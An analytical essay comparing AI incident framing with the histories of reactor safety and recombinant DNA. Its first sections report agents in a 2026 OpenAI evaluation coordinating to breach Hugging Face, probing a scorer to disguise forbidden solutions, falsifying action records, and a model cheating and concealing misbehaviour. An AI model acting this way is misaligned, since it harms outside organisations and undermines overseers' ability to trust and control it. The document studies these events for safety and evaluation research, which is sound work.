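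Each rule suits a different concern. An employer who wants work done as specified should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what an agent could achieve by any available means has a reason to count it as success, though finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the agent can do the task. Discarding the attempts makes sense if they show only that the test is faulty. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts can vary for the same model.

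According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest was nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The choice of criterion changed the estimate more than twentyfold but did not change the conclusion, because METR distrusted the estimates and had other evidence.

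METR mostly tested capability and considered alignment less important for catastrophic risk from current models. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such problems, partly by extensively monitoring its own internal use of models. Two weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a much more serious incident during tests that OpenAI was not monitoring in this way.

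### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a difficult test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, based on several models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI intended to keep the agents separate from one another and from the open internet.

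In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make forbidden solutions look legitimate. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, these agents appeared to be trying to deceive the scorer rather than a human reader.

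Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to get past. Some agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical.

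Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

Anthropic later disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and found no resulting harm. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent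 root-cause investigations*.

### From intrusion to "warning shot"

Hugging Face published the first description on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the event an "intrusion", matches it to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had predicted, and mentions a report to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) similarly describes an attacker that had stolen internal credentials.

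On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible for what it called a "security incident during model evaluation" and an "unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A week later, Fortune (2026) emphasised that the agents were completing a task, and cited a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, Simon Willison titled a blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

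By 26 August, OpenAI had changed its description of the incident to a "warning shot". It attributed the incident largely to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and wrote that current capabilities made loss of control possible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. Other accounts emphasised management. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the signs that staff had missed, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance.

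### Software failure or control problem

A sceptical article in Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It says that training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured environment with the standard safeguards turned off. It compares such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to find weaknesses.

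OpenAI's later tests partly support this view. The company found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used public ChatGPT's set-up and instructions. If that reduction had applied evenly, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700, and so few might never have organised one. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents can't ignore a rare failure, especially if one agent can recruit others.

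The *Breakthrough Journal* authors also call misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to hack. The two uses are compatible if "misaligned" means acting against what the developer intended, since a developer would object to both actions. The authors claim that every high-profile incident occurred in tests or training designed to probe a model's limits. This is now harder to defend as a general account of agent misbehaviour, because *Eurasia Review* reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models during regular use, although these had minimal effects.

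Those who see a control problem point out that the agents organised themselves on a scale OpenAI had not expected, whereas earlier reward hacking typically involved a single agent taking a shortcut, such as altering the tests for its own program. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. If pursuing a high score leads agents to break into other companies and falsify records, their overseers have a problem even if the agents are not conscious and have no lasting goals of their own.

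The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had earlier doubted that capable AI would necessarily escape control, take an intermediate view. *The Indian Express* reports that they now think companies have neglected basic controls more than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still do not consider this evidence that people are losing control, because the agents were working on assigned tasks, people could intervene, and the agents showed little sign of persistent independent goals.

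Whether the incident was a loss of control therefore depends partly on the definition. *Eurasia Review* proposes that control fails when the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action in the time available, including the time it takes to notice the action. This definition requires no proof of intent. OpenAI's control failed by this standard, because the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July. It did not fail by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because OpenAI began stopping the runs once it knew.

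### Tests, thresholds and decisions

The table lists the test and threshold each description suggests, and decisions made by autumn 2026 that fit it. The thresholds are inferred from the descriptions, and OpenAI has not adopted most of them as formal limits.

| Description | Test it suggests | Threshold it implies | Decisions that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Simulated attacks on the test environment | Any unauthorised access to an outside system | Hugging Face informed law enforcement; OpenAI restricted internet access and access to model weights |
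| Misconfigured test | The same test with normal safeguards switched on | Misbehaviour that continues despite the safeguards | OpenAI required monitoring in all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Reward hacking | Impossible tasks that offer a safe way to stop | A stated rate of cheating instead of stopping | OpenAI expanded scoring that rewards agents for stopping or asking for clarification |
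| Warning shot | Comparison of incidents over time and across companies | An incident more severe than earlier ones | OpenAI paused some training in August and most work on its strongest models in September |
| Loss of control | Ordering agents to stop and timing the response | Activity that people cannot stop in time | OpenAI told responders to pause activity after a severe alert unless they could dismiss it within 30 minutes |
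| Several of these | No single test | No single threshold | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators; the FTC investigated AI companies; six companies signed a White House accord |

The Associated Press reported that the September pause covered training, evaluation and tool use. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could have made that decision whether it saw the behaviour as reward hacking, a security risk or a loss of control.

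Outside evaluation is compatible with almost any of these descriptions, but its value depends on the terms set for the evaluators. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and Fortune (2026) notes that it asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. In Hindustan Times, Asma Shora objects that investigators struggled to get the full data and could not question the model involved. She calls for continuous audits, legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and more research on what models tend to do without being asked. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, which would help distinguish a tendency acquired in training from a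 fault in one test environment.

The White House accord of 29 September provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. Those provisions do not require the signatories to agree on whether agents scheme.

### Whether the descriptions affected the decisions

Most of these decisions are poor evidence for the causal claim because they fit several descriptions of the incident. Better isolation, for example, makes sense whether the incident is described as a security breach, a badly designed test or a loss of control. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards both to the incident and, separately, to the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model, so it might have paused training in August even if nobody had called the incident a warning shot.

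OpenAI's first description, in its post of 21 July, used the language of security but already mentioned a need for better alignment and monitoring. By late August the company had added training to make agents stop when a task was impossible and distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These measures fit the later description more closely, but OpenAI had meanwhile learned how many tasks were impossible and how agents had influenced one another. These findings could have led to both the later description and the added training.

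A comparison with Anthropic also suggests that the first description had limited influence. Reports of its July disclosure described misconfigured evaluations, a label that might have led the company only to correct the set-up. In August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies thus interrupted training, even though their incidents first became public under different descriptions. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic had seen OpenAI's incident and both companies were under public pressure.

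The FTC's probe provides even less support. An official confirmed the probe to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. Descriptions of that incident therefore could not have prompted the FTC to open the probe, although later descriptions may have affected what investigators asked.

Descriptions may have a larger effect on who gets blamed. The anthropologist and lawyer Petra Molnar told *The Indian Express* that companies call their systems autonomous when harm is spectacular and mere tools when it is mundane. In her view, both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot", addressed to "the world" as well as itself, does present one company's failure as a problem for the whole industry. But OpenAI also published its own mistakes and accepted costly delays, so avoiding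 responsibility cannot have been its only aim.

The best evidence that a description affected a decision comes from before the attack. By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company opened a security incident the next day, closed the gap it knew about, rebuilt the system and resumed its cyber evaluations. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' message board, but by 8 July agents had created another. Staff had treated the event as a system fault to repair. If they had described it as agents cooperating without permission, they would have had a reason to keep the evaluations paused.

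Even here, missing information may explain the decision better than wording does. In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. They may have called the event a security problem because that was all they could see. To distinguish between the two explanations, investigators would need to know whether anyone who had seen the May evidence helped decide to resume the tests, and what that person recommended.

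## What reactor safety and genetic engineering show over decades

Most AI tests and thresholds in use today are less than four years old, too recent to show whether an early description of a risk can keep its influence for decades. Nuclear power and genetic engineering have longer records. In both fields, experts settled early on a description of the main danger and built rules around it. Their histories can show whether that description could have been different, what kept it in place, and whether an accident, new evidence or politics changed it.

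### The sudden break of a large pipe

American officials first tried to protect the public from reactors by keeping people far away from them. In the late 1940s, a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed an exclusion radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that a 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site would have needed a radius of five miles (0.01 × √250,000). The formula soon proved unworkable even at that remote site.

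Reactors nearer to cities needed strong barriers and emergency equipment instead, and designers had to know what these should withstand. Regulators asked them to plan for the worst accidents they considered credible, first called "maximum credible accidents" and later "design-basis accidents". They counted a loss of outside electricity as credible, for example, but not a meteor strike. For water-cooled power reactors, the main benchmark became the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if emergency systems do not replace the lost water quickly.

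This choice was sensible because engineers could calculate the effects of a large break, and equipment that could handle the fastest loss of water seemed likely to handle slower ones. In 1973, after long public hearings, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, capped the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding in such an accident at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Companies had to analyse smaller breaks too, but the largest one dominated the debate and much of the design work.

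Research money followed the same description. According to Idaho National Laboratory, builders broke ground in October 1964 for the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor that engineers intended to wreck. In the planned final test, operators would break an 18-inch coolant pipe, delay the control rods and cut off the cooling water. The engineers had to redo their safety studies when the fuel cladding changed in 1965, and the project later shifted towards testing emergency cooling. The *Overview of the LOFT experimental program* describes six tests without nuclear heat, which the team completed in April 1978, and a proposal to start the nuclear programme with five more pipe-break tests. The first took place that December. *Time* put that test's cost at $10 million and reported critics' complaint that nobody had properly tested an emergency cooling system in 27 years of atomic power.

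### What the Reactor Safety Study found

By then, the government had already funded a different way of describing the danger. From 1972 to 1975, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led a team of about 60 people who tried to estimate the probability of many possible accidents, instead of designing for the worst one. They used event trees, which trace what might work or fail after an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace the ways a particular system can fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

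The team analysed two plants in detail. One was Surry in Virginia, a pressurised-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling.

| Diameter of the break at Surry | Breaks per 10,000 reactor-years | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 | 6 |
| ½ inch to 2 inches | 10 | 20 |

Once a pipe had broken, the estimated chance of a core melt was 2 to 3 percent whatever the size of the break. The smallest breaks contributed about seven times as much to the total chance of a melt as the largest because they were ten times as likely. They also needed different equipment, since the pressure inside the reactor stays high after a small break and only high-pressure pumps can force water in. Human error also mattered. In one important sequence after a large break, the core melted because cooling failed when operators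 had to realign the system by hand.

The ranking changed when the team looked at the size of the radioactive release instead of the number of melts. The largest estimated releases at Surry came mostly from the failure of two valves in series, which could let water escape outside the containment building. Plant staff could not tell whether one of the valves had already failed. The team calculated that testing each valve separately every month would make the double failure about 20 times less likely. By estimating many accident sequences, the team had found a gap in routine testing that was unrelated to the size of the pipe.

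These findings had little effect on the NRC's priorities. In September 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded in an outside review, the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that the agency's researchers and regulators were both paying too little attention to small breaks, human error and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down).

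The NRC had some reason to distrust the Study. Lewis and colleagues found that it greatly understated its uncertainties, used some wrong statistical methods and was very hard to follow. Its executive summary, by far the most widely read part, compared reactor accidents with meteor strikes but did not mention that small breaks dominated the estimates for Surry. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary in January 1979. But the reviewers had criticised the absolute probabilities much more than the ranking of accidents, which they counted among the Study's achievements. An official who doubted the estimate of 20 core melts per million reactor-years could therefore still have moved money towards small breaks.

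### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, as it should have, but then stuck open. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, as it would through a small broken pipe. The operators believed, from one instrument reading, that the system contained too much water. Their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

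A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had also reduced the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the company did not pass the warning on to other plants before the accident.

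President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It criticised the industry and the NRC for concentrating on large breaks and on equipment. A large break requires a response so fast that it must be automatic, whereas a smaller accident may develop slowly and depend on what people do. The commission argued that combinations of minor failures deserved thorough study because they were likely to happen much more often. It also pointed out that, by the Reactor Safety Study's figures, American plants had already run long enough for an accident like this to be expected.

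The NRC then required new analyses of small breaks, better control-room instruments and more realistic operator training. The LOFT programme also changed. The *Quick Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L3-2* describes a simulation on 7 February 1980 of a break in a one-inch pipe. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*, the programme ran 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, including a simulation of Three Mile Island. *Review of LOFT [Loss-of-Fluid Test] Large Break experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) counts 11 large-break tests in all, six of them without nuclear heat, so most of the 38 scenarios must have simulated something other than large breaks.

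The accident may not be the only reason for this. The 1978 plan already included six nuclear test series, and L3-2 was part of the second, so the team might have tested some small breaks anyway. The accident clearly changed what the NRC required of plant owners, but its effect on the LOFT schedule is less certain.

### Why the large break lasted

In 1953, the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed another way to describe a disaster, as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes whose probabilities engineers could estimate separately and combine. The accident at Three Mile Island 26 years later happened much like this. But Bartel reports that General Electric found within eight months of the proposal that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and the statisticians and reactor engineers did not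 know each other's fields. The company admitted in 1964 that further efforts had also failed.

In the 1950s, regulators had little choice but to use an accident they could calculate. By the 1970s they had alternatives, but the large break already had legal criteria, computer models, specialists and a test reactor behind it. This looks like path dependence, in which each step makes the next one in the same direction easier. Doubts about probabilities also played a part. Stephen Hanauer, a leading technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, questioned whether analysts had considered all the ways a reactor could fail and whether they had adequate data. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and reported that the NRC had long known of many of the deficiencies but, given its strategy, had not considered most of them important.

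That strategy changed little in the more than three years after the new evidence became public, then changed within months of an accident. Even so, plants were still legally required to be able to handle the large break. In 2005, the NRC proposed relaxing the rules for the very largest breaks because such breaks were so unlikely, but it later abandoned the proposal.

The original description was useful. Engineers had designed the containment building at Three Mile Island to survive a large break, and it kept nearly all of the most dangerous radioactive material inside. The mistake was to assume that protection against the worst accident would also be enough for the more likely ones.

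### Asilomar and escape from the laboratory

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different organisms. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, including those that would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

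The summary statement of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA described the danger mainly as a new organism that might escape from a laboratory and infect people or disrupt the environment. It recommended containment in proportion to the estimated risk, using both physical barriers, such as sealed rooms, and biological ones, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA that would not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

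| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess and expected to be very small | Lab coats, no eating, drinking or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to change an organism's behaviour much | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of producing something harmful | Lower air pressure than outside, gloves, weakened bacteria |
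| High | Potentially severe hazards | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste |

Participants also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments at all, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into binding conditions for the research it funded. It set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. For riskier work, it also required a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, of which no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under test conditions that imitated escape. Describing the danger as escape thus led directly to a survival test with a numerical threshold. The threshold still left room for judgement about scale, because a litre of dense culture can contain 10¹² bacteria, of which 10,000 would survive at the permitted rate.

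The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and the meeting gave little time to who should decide about the technology. A practical reason was that they had four days to settle whether the postponed experiments could go ahead. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues, less generously, that treating the problem as a technical matter of containment kept decisions in the hands of scientists. The omission of weapons looks serious in hindsight. Testing whether bacteria survive outside a laboratory offers no protection against people who intend to release them, and at about that time the Soviet Union was secretly building up Biopreparat, an organisation that would apply genetic engineering to weapons.

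### The quick relaxation of the American rules

The NIH relaxed its strict guidelines from January 1979 and had exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, by the early 1980s. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears directly by inserting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found that this was a far less effective way to infect the mice than using the virus itself.

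Politics also contributed. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Scientists lobbied against strict legislation, and companies were starting to see commercial uses. Wright argues that officials stretched the Falmouth conclusions, which concerned one weakened strain, to justify relaxing the rules much more widely. This criticism of their reasoning is fair, although decades of laboratory work since have not produced the epidemic people feared in 1975.

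In genetic engineering, unlike in reactor safety, evidence weakened an early description of the risk within about four years and without an accident. One likely reason is that biologists stood to gain. They had to work under the containment rules and could run the experiments that showed the rules to be excessive. In reactor safety, a finding that small breaks mattered meant more work for plant owners and regulators. The Asilomar statement had also called for continual reassessment, so relaxing the rules did not require anyone to admit that the conference had been wrong.

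The fear that led to the four biosafety levels has faded, but laboratories that handle dangerous microbes still use them, whether or not anyone has altered the microbes' DNA.

### Regulating the product or the method

Containment could not be used for altered organisms that companies wanted to release on purpose, for instance by planting them in fields. In 1986, the White House published a Coordinated Framework under which existing agencies would judge the products of biotechnology under existing laws for food, pesticides and plant pests. It did not treat the use of genetic engineering as a special danger in itself. The European Community instead adopted directives in 1990 that applied to organisms because of the method used to make them. The current European directive, from 2001, covers organisms with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination.

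The American system is based partly on how a plant is made, not just on the finished product. For decades, the Department of Agriculture decided whether to review a plant partly by whether developers had used DNA from a plant pest, often a bacterium used to insert genes. In 2020, the department adopted rules based more on the resulting trait, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024.

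Europe's definition had its clearest effect in July 2018, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on newer methods of mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without inserting foreign DNA. Breeders had long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the directive exempted the resulting plants. The court held that this exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. A plant with a single gene-edited mutation therefore needed a full safety assessment and a label, even if radiation had produced the same mutation in an exempt plant. The ruling followed from the law's purpose, but a regulator who assessed the finished plant rather than the method would find it hard to justify.

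The European Commission proposed separate rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques" in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Plants with changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the existing requirements, though their seeds would carry a label. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides would not qualify, so the new category depends partly on the trait. Other edited plants would stay under the existing requirements. The text sets a two-year transition after it enters into force, so the 2001 directive still governs these plants in October 2026.

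Europe knew of the American model in 1990 and could have chosen differently. The definition then became hard to change because approvals, labels and import checks depended on it, and organic farmers and retailers built promises to customers around it. Public distrust made change even harder. The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government acknowledged a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness. That scandal damaged trust in officials who said that food was safe, although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. No accident with a modified crop led to the strict rules or their partial revision. New techniques made the old boundary look arbitrary, and politicians took more than seven years after the court's ruling to agree on a new one.

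The United States and Europe began with much the same account of the dangers of genetic engineering. The Asilomar conference and the first NIH guidelines singled out a method, recombinant DNA, and European governments adopted similar laboratory controls. Within 15 years, US and European laws had diverged. This counts against the strong claim that the first description of a risk determines later rules, and it suggests that the description a legislature writes into law may matter more than the first one.

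### How far two cases can go

These two histories are useful because their disputes were long and well documented, so they cannot show how often first descriptions of a risk last. Suppose experts described 100 technological risks badly at first and quietly corrected 90 of the descriptions within a few years. If historians wrote mainly about the other ten, a reader would conclude that early mistakes nearly always persist.

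Three Mile Island is famous because of its accident, and knowing about the accident also affected what investigators found in the archives. They knew that a valve had stuck open, so they could search for earlier warnings about stuck valves, and they found them. The same files presumably held many warnings about faults that never caused an accident, and in 1978, the year before the accident, it was much harder to tell which ones deserved attention. Accounts of Asilomar have the opposite bias, since scientists often retell it as a success and the feared epidemic never came.

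## How to detect framing effects in an evaluation programme

A match between an early description of a hazard and an organisation's tests doesn't show that the description influenced the tests, because the hazard itself may have shaped both. Social scientists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one causal explanation. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *Safety by Measurement* that people who create a benchmark are in effect stating what they think is important to measure, and that benchmarks then influence the direction of research.

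Good practice also produces evaluation criteria that match the early framing of a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts an organisation emphasises, which tools it uses and how it measures success. To detect a framing effect, researchers therefore have to vary the description of a hazard while keeping the hazard the same, or look for problems that the description may have led evaluators to miss.

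| Method | What researchers compare | Use in AI evaluation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised redescription | Responses to the same evidence under different labels | Apparently none on human evaluators; related experiments on automated auditors |
| Parallel teams | Answers to one question from teams that choose their own methods | Comparisons of testing tools; apparently no large study of teams |
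| Hindcasting | A known incident and the tests in force before it | At least one small study of a single system |
| Open-ended search | Problems found without a fixed list and problems that existing tests cover | In use by developers and a government institute since 2025 |
| Comparison of institutions | Organisations that described one risk differently | Only after the fact |

### Randomised redescription

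The organisers prepare a file on one incident, such as the logs of an agent that uploaded customer records without permission. They make two versions that differ only in the label, for example "security breach" and "sign of misaligned goals", and give each evaluator one at random. Each evaluator works alone and writes down which tests to run first, what result would be worrying and what the developer should do in the meantime. People who don't know which label an evaluator saw then sort the answers.

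Suppose that 60 percent of the evaluators who read "sign of misaligned goals" would stop using the agent, compared with 40 percent of those who read "security breach". Since both groups had the same evidence, the label would be the most likely explanation, provided that the groups were large enough to rule out chance. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

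Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which means the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the study needs about 97 people per group, or 194 in total.

AI evaluation is a small profession, so recruiting 194 people would be difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement on what safety researchers should work on, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. That is only a rough guide to the size of the profession, because many evaluators did not contribute and many contributors do not design tests. An experiment with 100 such people, 50 in each group, would have only about a 52 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40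 and 60 percent. It would reach 80 percent power only for a difference of about 28 points, such as 36 against 64 percent. Detecting a 10-point difference, such as 45 against 55 percent, with the same power would take about 390 people per group. If a single company ran the experiment on its own 20 evaluators and found no effect, the result would be almost no evidence that framing has no effect.

Organisers can collect more data from a small group by giving each evaluator several incident files, each with a randomly chosen label. Thirty evaluators with eight files each would produce 240 judgements. These would provide less information than judgements from 240 different people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other and some evaluators would guess the test's purpose after a few files.

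A label can also carry information, since an evaluator who reads "sign of misaligned goals" may reasonably assume that its author had seen evidence that isn't in the file. The organisers could make this less likely by telling everyone that the author had only the same file. They could find out which group chose better tests by using a system in which they had planted a fault and checking which group's tests would have found it.

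### Parallel teams

One way to detect framing effects is to give several teams the same system and the same question, such as whether a customer-service agent is safe to release, without telling them how to answer it. Before choosing a method, each team writes a short description of the main danger. If teams with similar descriptions choose similar tests and reach similar conclusions, while teams with different descriptions disagree, a framing effect is one possible explanation.

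The best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), asked 29 teams with 61 analysts whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team had the same records of 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs about the answer, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread.

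The results may have varied partly because the teams understood the question differently. It could mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether referees treat them differently from otherwise similar players. The second reading requires analysts to adjust for factors such as playing position, since defenders get more red cards. When later researchers settled on the second reading and ran 486 versions of the analysis, the median estimate was almost the same, at 1.28, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06. They chose the range of versions themselves, which accounts for some of the narrowing. Still, the interpretation of the question seems to have mattered more than the later technical choices. The question "is this agent safe to release?" is much vaguer than the one about red cards.

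*Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), a small study, applied two testing tools to the same data-analysis agents. One tool generated ordinary business queries, and the other generated attacks. Together they found 24 new failures, with no overlap. The first found faulty database queries and invented database structures, while the second found that agents revealed their confidential instructions and the locations of stored files. Some of this difference was inevitable because the tools use different inputs by design. The result shows how much an organisation could miss by using only one tool, but it can't show that teams free to choose their methods would diverge in the same way.

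Parallel teams take a lot of time and work. The football project took 20 months, and four of the 33 teams that submitted a first analysis did not submit a final one. With few teams, it is also hard to tell whether a difference in their choices came from the descriptions they were given. Suppose the organisers assign one description to three teams and another to three others at random, and all three teams with the first description choose a certain test while none of the others do. If three of the six teams would have chosen that test whichever description they received, all three would still end up in the same group 10 percent of the time (2 of the 20 possible assignments). With eight teams split evenly in the same way, the figure falls to about 3 percent (2 of 70). Agreement between teams is also hard to interpret, because people who trained in the same field may all have started from the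 same description.

### Hindcasting

Evaluators can check a programme against past incidents, much as meteorologists test a forecasting model against past weather. They collect the tests and thresholds in force on the day before an incident, and ask whether any test measured the behaviour that occurred, whether the result would have crossed a threshold, and whether anyone would then have had to act.

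*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes such a check on a single AI agent system in regular use. The researchers asked whether their own audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, the audit missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. The checks the researchers added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 incidents. They conclude that an audit is good at stopping known faults from returning, but that people need other ways to find new ones.

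A score of zero out of 15 does not mean that the audit was useless, because a fault that an audit catches never becomes an incident. If an organisation's tests catch 90 of 100 faults and the other ten cause incidents, a hindcast of those ten will also give a detection rate of zero. The reasons for the misses are therefore more informative than their number:

- Nobody had thought of the behaviour.
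- Staff knew about it but considered it outside the programme's scope.
- Staff wanted to test for it but had no workable method.
- A test measured it, but the threshold was too high.

A framing effect would be most plausible if many misses occurred for the second reason and early documents described the risk in a way that excluded those behaviours. If most occurred for the third, measurement difficulty would be the better explanation. Real cases can be hard to sort. Either a narrow view of safety or haste could explain why OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update. The Hugging Face incident is somewhat clearer, because OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would stay within their assigned environment.

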